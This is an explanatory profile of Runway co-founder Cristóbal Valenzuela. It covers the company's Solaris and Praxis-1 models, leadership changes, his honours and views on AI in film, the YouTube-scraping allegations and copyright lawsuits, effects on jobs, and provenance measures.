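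Solaris applies the idea to software. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026), published on August 31, gives the example of a clothing shop where the picture of the showroom is the interface, and a shopper drags a shirt from the rack onto a photograph of herself. A shop also has to keep its prices and labels legible for a whole session, which generated video has historically done badly. Runway acknowledges this, and also that generating every frame costs more than serving an ordinary web page. It sees a second use in training agents, which tend to learn the layout of one hotel website and then fail on another.

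### Robots

Runway announced Praxis-1 on September 30, 2026 and released it on November 11. It takes camera images, a robot's current position and a task, and predicts the next stretch of video together with the movements that would produce it. The argument for it is that data from robots is scarce because recording them at work is slow and expensive, while people upload more video of everyday life each day than any laboratory could collect.

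Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) directly tests that reasoning. Researchers trained one model on ordinary web video and another on video of robots controlled remotely by people, then fine-tuned both for the same placing task. The first missed its target by an average of 16.1 centimetres and the second by 16.0, a difference well within the margin of error. This is good evidence that web video can replace the expensive robot video at this stage of training, although an error of 16 centimetres is still too large for stacking a shelf.

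The released model has 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It completed 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, an Nvidia robotics benchmark, according to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026). FLUX 3 Action, second in Runway's table, completed 42.9%. It comes from Black Forest Labs, which Rombach, Blattmann and Esser founded after their work on latent diffusion. If both models made 1,200 independent attempts, Runway's succeeded about 40 more times, and two equally good models would differ by that much roughly one time in ten. π0.5, an older open model, completed 28.0%, too far behind Runway's model for luck to explain the gap.

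There is less evidence from real robots. Noble Machines, which makes a legged humanoid, gave the model thirty minutes of examples of plank handling in a warehouse, and the model then cleared a disordered pile six times out of ten. O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, doubts whether such models will cope when unexpected contact makes the predicted video wrong. He thinks the licence matters more than the benchmark ranking, because small hardware companies can adapt Praxis-1 and run it on their own robots without sending data to an outside supplier.

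Runway keeps its main video models closed but chose to publish Praxis-1. The company argued that American leadership in physical AI depends on more open models, and that hardware makers want to inspect and change what they run. Praxis-1 also fits Runway's commercial ties to Nvidia, which owns shares in Runway and makes the chips the model runs on, from the data centre to the robot.

Runway works on films, games, interfaces and robots, which is a lot for a company of its size. Asked about this in JDN's *Les modèles de Runway seront extrêmement utiles en robotique* (2026), Germanidis called it undeniably a risk. He said Runway was concentrating on robotics and games, had not started on the life sciences, and still had storytelling at its core.

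### Two chief executives

Germanidis became co-CEO on February 26, 2026. Runway said in *New Leaders to Support Our Next Phase of Growth* (2026) that the title "simply formalizes a structure that already existed", and credited him with driving its research. Sindi took over as chief technology officer, and Michelle Kwon became chief operating officer.

Runway gave no matching description of Valenzuela's job. Judging by their public work, Germanidis leads the work on the models. He announced the world model research, is an author of the Solaris paper and explains the technology to the press. Valenzuela has written the funding announcements and been the company's main spokesman on film. The division is not strict, since Germanidis published the sales figures and the year-end forecast in 2026. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Valenzuela was stepping back.

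### A laboratory in Chile

Valenzuela and Matamala visited Chile in the late winter of 2026 to explore opening a robotics laboratory there. The laboratory would develop new software and train Runway's models on real situations from industry. The founders said Chile had the engineers, and that its mining, fish farming and agriculture could use the results. They also wanted to open it in the country where they grew up and earned their first degrees. The newspaper El Mercurio welcomed the idea in an editorial on September 4, which GDA, a group of Latin American newspapers, republished as *Inteligencia artificial y Chile*.

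The choice of industries makes technical sense because web video includes plenty of kitchens and streets but much less from inside copper mines or salmon farms. A laboratory near those sites could collect the data that Praxis-1 lacks.

The founders met government officials in Santiago during the visit, according to *Los planes de Runway* (Olmos, 2026). Neither Runway nor the government appears to have announced an agreement since.

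## What is he honoured for, what is he criticised for, and how does he answer?

Most of Valenzuela's honours, and most of the criticism of him, concern the spread of generated video into film.

### Honours

TIME magazine has put Valenzuela on two lists that short biographies tend to treat as one. On September 7, 2023, it released the TIME100 AI, its first list of the hundred most influential people in artificial intelligence. *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) places him under Innovators, alongside the musician Grimes and the filmmaker Lilly Wachowski. The magazine gave no formal citation, but its profile of him described Runway as one of the most prominent AI video companies and suggested that Hollywood's striking actors might regard him as "public enemy No. 1".

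TIME100 Next is a separate list for people "still on the rise" in any field. The 2025 edition came out on September 30, according to the Philippine news site The Post (*An acolyte, advocate, a mayor, Kpop demon hunter, and Superman*). TIME (2025) put Valenzuela under Phenoms, among singers, actors and athletes. Jane Rosenthal, a film producer and co-founder of the Tribeca Festival, wrote his citation, which appears in NYU ITP's *ITP Alum Cristóbal Valenzuela on Time100 Next List*. She praised him for "lowering the barrier of entry" to filmmaking and singled out the Hundred Film Fund. A third TIME list, the TIME100 Companies of June 2023, honoured Runway rather than Valenzuela himself.

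The Washington Post named Valenzuela to its Post Next 50 in early 2026 because AI had "created a firestorm in Hollywood" and he was at the centre of it. NYU Tisch, his old school, republished the newspaper's profile on February 16 and also featured him at its 2026 gala. The school's biography of him for the gala covers his career and mentions TIME100 Next and the Post list, but does not explain his part in the event or why he was chosen.

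Lists like these measure prominence. Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, writes that TIME's journalists spent months gathering recommendations from dozens of sources, then cut hundreds of nominations to a hundred. They did not test anyone's technology. A place on the list did not imply approval, and it also included Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about AI's dangers. TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, whose venture arm had invested in Runway ten weeks earlier. The magazine disclosed this investment in its profile of Valenzuela, and there is no evidence that it affected the choice.

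### His case for AI in art

Valenzuela argues that generated video is a new medium, and people who see it only as a cheaper way to make the old kind of film miss most of it. In June 2023 he told TIME that 150 years of stories had rested on one idea of how film works, and that "a completely new paradigm" was beginning. In the Post's 2026 profile he compared AI to photography, which he said was not a better version of oil painting, and called AI "a new medium that requires a new sort of artist".

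Jacob Adler's festival winner, *Total Pixel Space*, is a good example of what Valenzuela means, because its subject suits a machine that produces images. The medium may well be new, but Runway's best-known professional uses have been more ordinary, such as clean-up work and marketing images, and studios have often wanted it to do existing work faster.

His argument about access is stronger. He told TIME in September 2023 that filmmaking was still extremely expensive and hard to learn, and that easier tools would bring stories from people audiences had never heard from. "The best movies are yet to be made," he said. Phones had already made cameras cheap, so the tools save money mainly on sets, crews and effects, where independent filmmakers usually run out of money. The growth of Runway's festival shows that many people want to use such tools, but not how many of them couldn't have made a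 film before.

Valenzuela also believes artists should shape the tools. In the same interview he said the three founders had met in art school and that Runway was "driven to help serve artists". That fairly describes the founders, but artists whose work went into training Runway's models had no comparable say in the tools, which is the basis of the most serious complaint against the company.

### The training data

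Runway released Gen-3 in June 2024. When TechCrunch asked Germanidis that month where the training data had come from, he said Runway used "curated, internal datasets". In late July, 404 Media's *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission* reported, citing a leaked spreadsheet, that staff across the company had collected thousands of videos from popular YouTube creators and brands, along with pirated films, for a model codenamed Jupiter, which Runway released as Gen-3.

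The spreadsheet is strong evidence of what Runway's staff gathered, but weaker evidence of which videos were used to train the finished model, because researchers usually discard some of what they collect. Germanidis's answer is consistent with the spreadsheet, since a company can curate an internal dataset from other people's videos. He gave that answer before the leak, so he was not responding to it.

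In September 2025 The Atlantic reported a larger figure, about 15 million scraped YouTube videos, but that total covers several companies and is not a count of Runway's downloads.

### The lawsuits

Runway is a defendant in at least five copyright suits. Three of them concern YouTube and were filed within ten days of one another, according to AI Law Wiki's *Businessing LLC v Runway AI Inc*.

| Case | Filed | Federal court | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
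|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | January 2023, with Runway added in November | Northern California | Artists' images in Stable Diffusion's training data | Main copyright claims proceeding |
| *Ace Cam v. Runway AI* | February 18, 2026 | Southern New York | YouTube videos | Probably the case that a judge refused to dismiss |
| *Gardner v. Runway AI* | February 23, 2026 | Central California | YouTube videos | No ruling known |
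| *Businessing v. Runway AI* | February 27, 2026 | Central California | YouTube videos | Possibly merged with *Ace Cam* |
| *EVOX Productions v. Stability AI* | July 2026 | Central California | Car photographs in Stable Diffusion's training data | Hearing on dismissal set for January 11, 2027 |

The merger is uncertain because AI Law Wiki alone reports it, and the two suits began in different states.

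The YouTube suits rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026) reported that the plaintiff in the *Businessing* case accused Runway of using a video-downloading program to get past YouTube's protections.

David Vance Gardner, who publishes videos on YouTube, argues in his complaint, *Gardner v. Runway* (2026), that using a program to extract a video's file bypasses a technical protection, even though the video is free to watch. YouTube lets anyone stream a video but withholds the file, and even paying subscribers can only save a video inside YouTube's app, for up to 29 days. Gardner cites a former employee's account that Runway used automated tools and took steps to avoid detection. He also alleges that Runway's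 chief executive has refused to disclose which videos the company used.

The DMCA forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access. For a lock that only prevents copying, it forbids selling or distributing tools to break it, but not breaking it. If a court decides that YouTube's restrictions only prevent copying, Gardner's main claim may well fail.

He also makes a weaker argument based on a YouTube setting that lets outside companies train AI on a creator's videos and is off by default. YouTube introduced the setting in December 2024, months after Gen-3 came out, so its general ban on automated scraping is more relevant.

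The sums could be large. The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and Gardner treats every download as a separate act. He estimates that more than a million creators or rights-holders belong to the class he wants to represent. With one download each, the damages would be:

1,000,000 × $200 = $200 million, up to 1,000,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 billion

The upper figure is nearly three times all the money Runway has raised. But Gardner would first have to prove downloading on that scale, and the leaked spreadsheet lists only thousands of videos. For 10,000 downloads, the range would be $2 million to $25 million, which Runway could afford.

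The plaintiffs won an important early ruling in the autumn. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reported by November 3, 2026 that a federal judge in New York had refused to dismiss a proposed class action over YouTube videos. The case was probably *Ace Cam*, which the company behind Random Golf Club filed there. Gardner's case had gone to Judge Dolly M. Gee in California, according to Law360's *David Vance Gardner v. Runway AI, Inc* (2026).

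At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling does not establish that Runway scraped anything. It does bring the plaintiffs closer to demanding internal documents, which could reveal more about the training data than Runway has disclosed so far.

Other companies have lost similar motions. A judge let claims against Snap go ahead in August (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026), and claims against Apple had also survived by October (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). The judge in the case covered by Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. These rulings are encouraging for the creators suing Runway, but they don't bind the court in New York.

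The other two suits stem from Stable Diffusion. In *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*, Runway tried to have a group of artists' claims dismissed. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick dismissed their DMCA claims but let their main copyright claims proceed. There appears to have been no final judgment.

EVOX, a car photography company, sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* put the number of photographs at 100,000 or more. The defendants' replies appear in PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), a summary by a site that tracks copyright cases. Stability AI argued on October 12 that:

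- the training was fair use, a US defence that permits some unlicensed copying
- EVOX sued too late, because the model and its training data had been public since October 2022 and the time limit is three years
- EVOX was trying to own a photographic "look", with white backgrounds and a particular camera height, which copyright does not protect

Runway made similar arguments and added that it did not train the model. In the 2022 quarrel over version 1.5, however, Valenzuela had argued that a Runway researcher helped develop Stable Diffusion. Both statements can be true, since helping to design a model is different from running its training, but Runway stressed its part in Stable Diffusion more readily when the subject was credit.

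In late October 2026, Runway asked to file a brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use in the cases brought by authors and news publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). Law professors and some AI startups wanted to support the authors and publishers. A win for OpenAI would help Runway most in the Stable Diffusion suits, but it might do little in the YouTube suits, which concern how Runway obtained the videos rather than what it did with them.

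### Jobs

When TIME profiled Valenzuela in September 2023, actors were on strike, partly because studios might generate scenes with AI. The Post found Hollywood still divided in 2026. Some saw Runway as a danger to filmmaking as a profession, and others expected its tools to let anyone with a computer make a feature film.

Critics of AI in film often cite a January 2024 survey of 300 entertainment leaders by the research firm CVL Economics. Three quarters of them said that AI had already helped their companies to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs. CVL estimated that generative AI would harm nearly 204,000 jobs over the following three years. The Animation Guild, a union, helped commission the work. The estimate covers all generative AI across the whole entertainment industry, so nobody can work out Runway's share from it.

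Valenzuela conceded to TIME that many creative jobs would disappear if the technology progressed as he expected. He drew a comparison with silent-film orchestras, saying that audiences had collectively decided they preferred sound.

He is right that few people would give up sound to bring the orchestras back. The comparison is less comforting for the people affected, because a violinist who lost a job in a cinema did not usually become a sound engineer. The comparison also leaves out the training data. Studios paid the musicians who recorded film scores, whereas the creators suing Runway say it took their work without paying. Many artists might accept competition from a new medium more readily if it had not been developed using their work without permission.

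By 2026 he was blunter, telling the Post that "AI is basically eating Hollywood" and that he expected it to keep consuming video and entertainment quickly. Runway funds some filmmakers through the Hundred Film Fund, but the grants go to people who use its technology and don't help storyboard artists or effects workers who have lost jobs to it.

### Deception, safety and regulation

A company that sells realistic video also makes it easier to fake events. When Runway announced Gen-3 Alpha in June 2024, it promised an in-house system for moderating images and video, and support for C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin. The record helps honest users prove how a clip was made, but a dishonest user can make a copy without it by playing the clip on a screen and filming it.

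Those are the company's measures, and neither of Valenzuela's best-known profiles, in TIME and the Post, covers his own views on deception, regulation or the wider risks of AI. Jacobs introduced the 2023 TIME list by discussing a public statement from that May, in which hundreds of AI scientists and executives called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Neither profile includes a comment from Valenzuela on the statement. Both were mainly about film and the future of Runway, so the omission is not evidence that he dismisses the risks or shares the signatories' concern.
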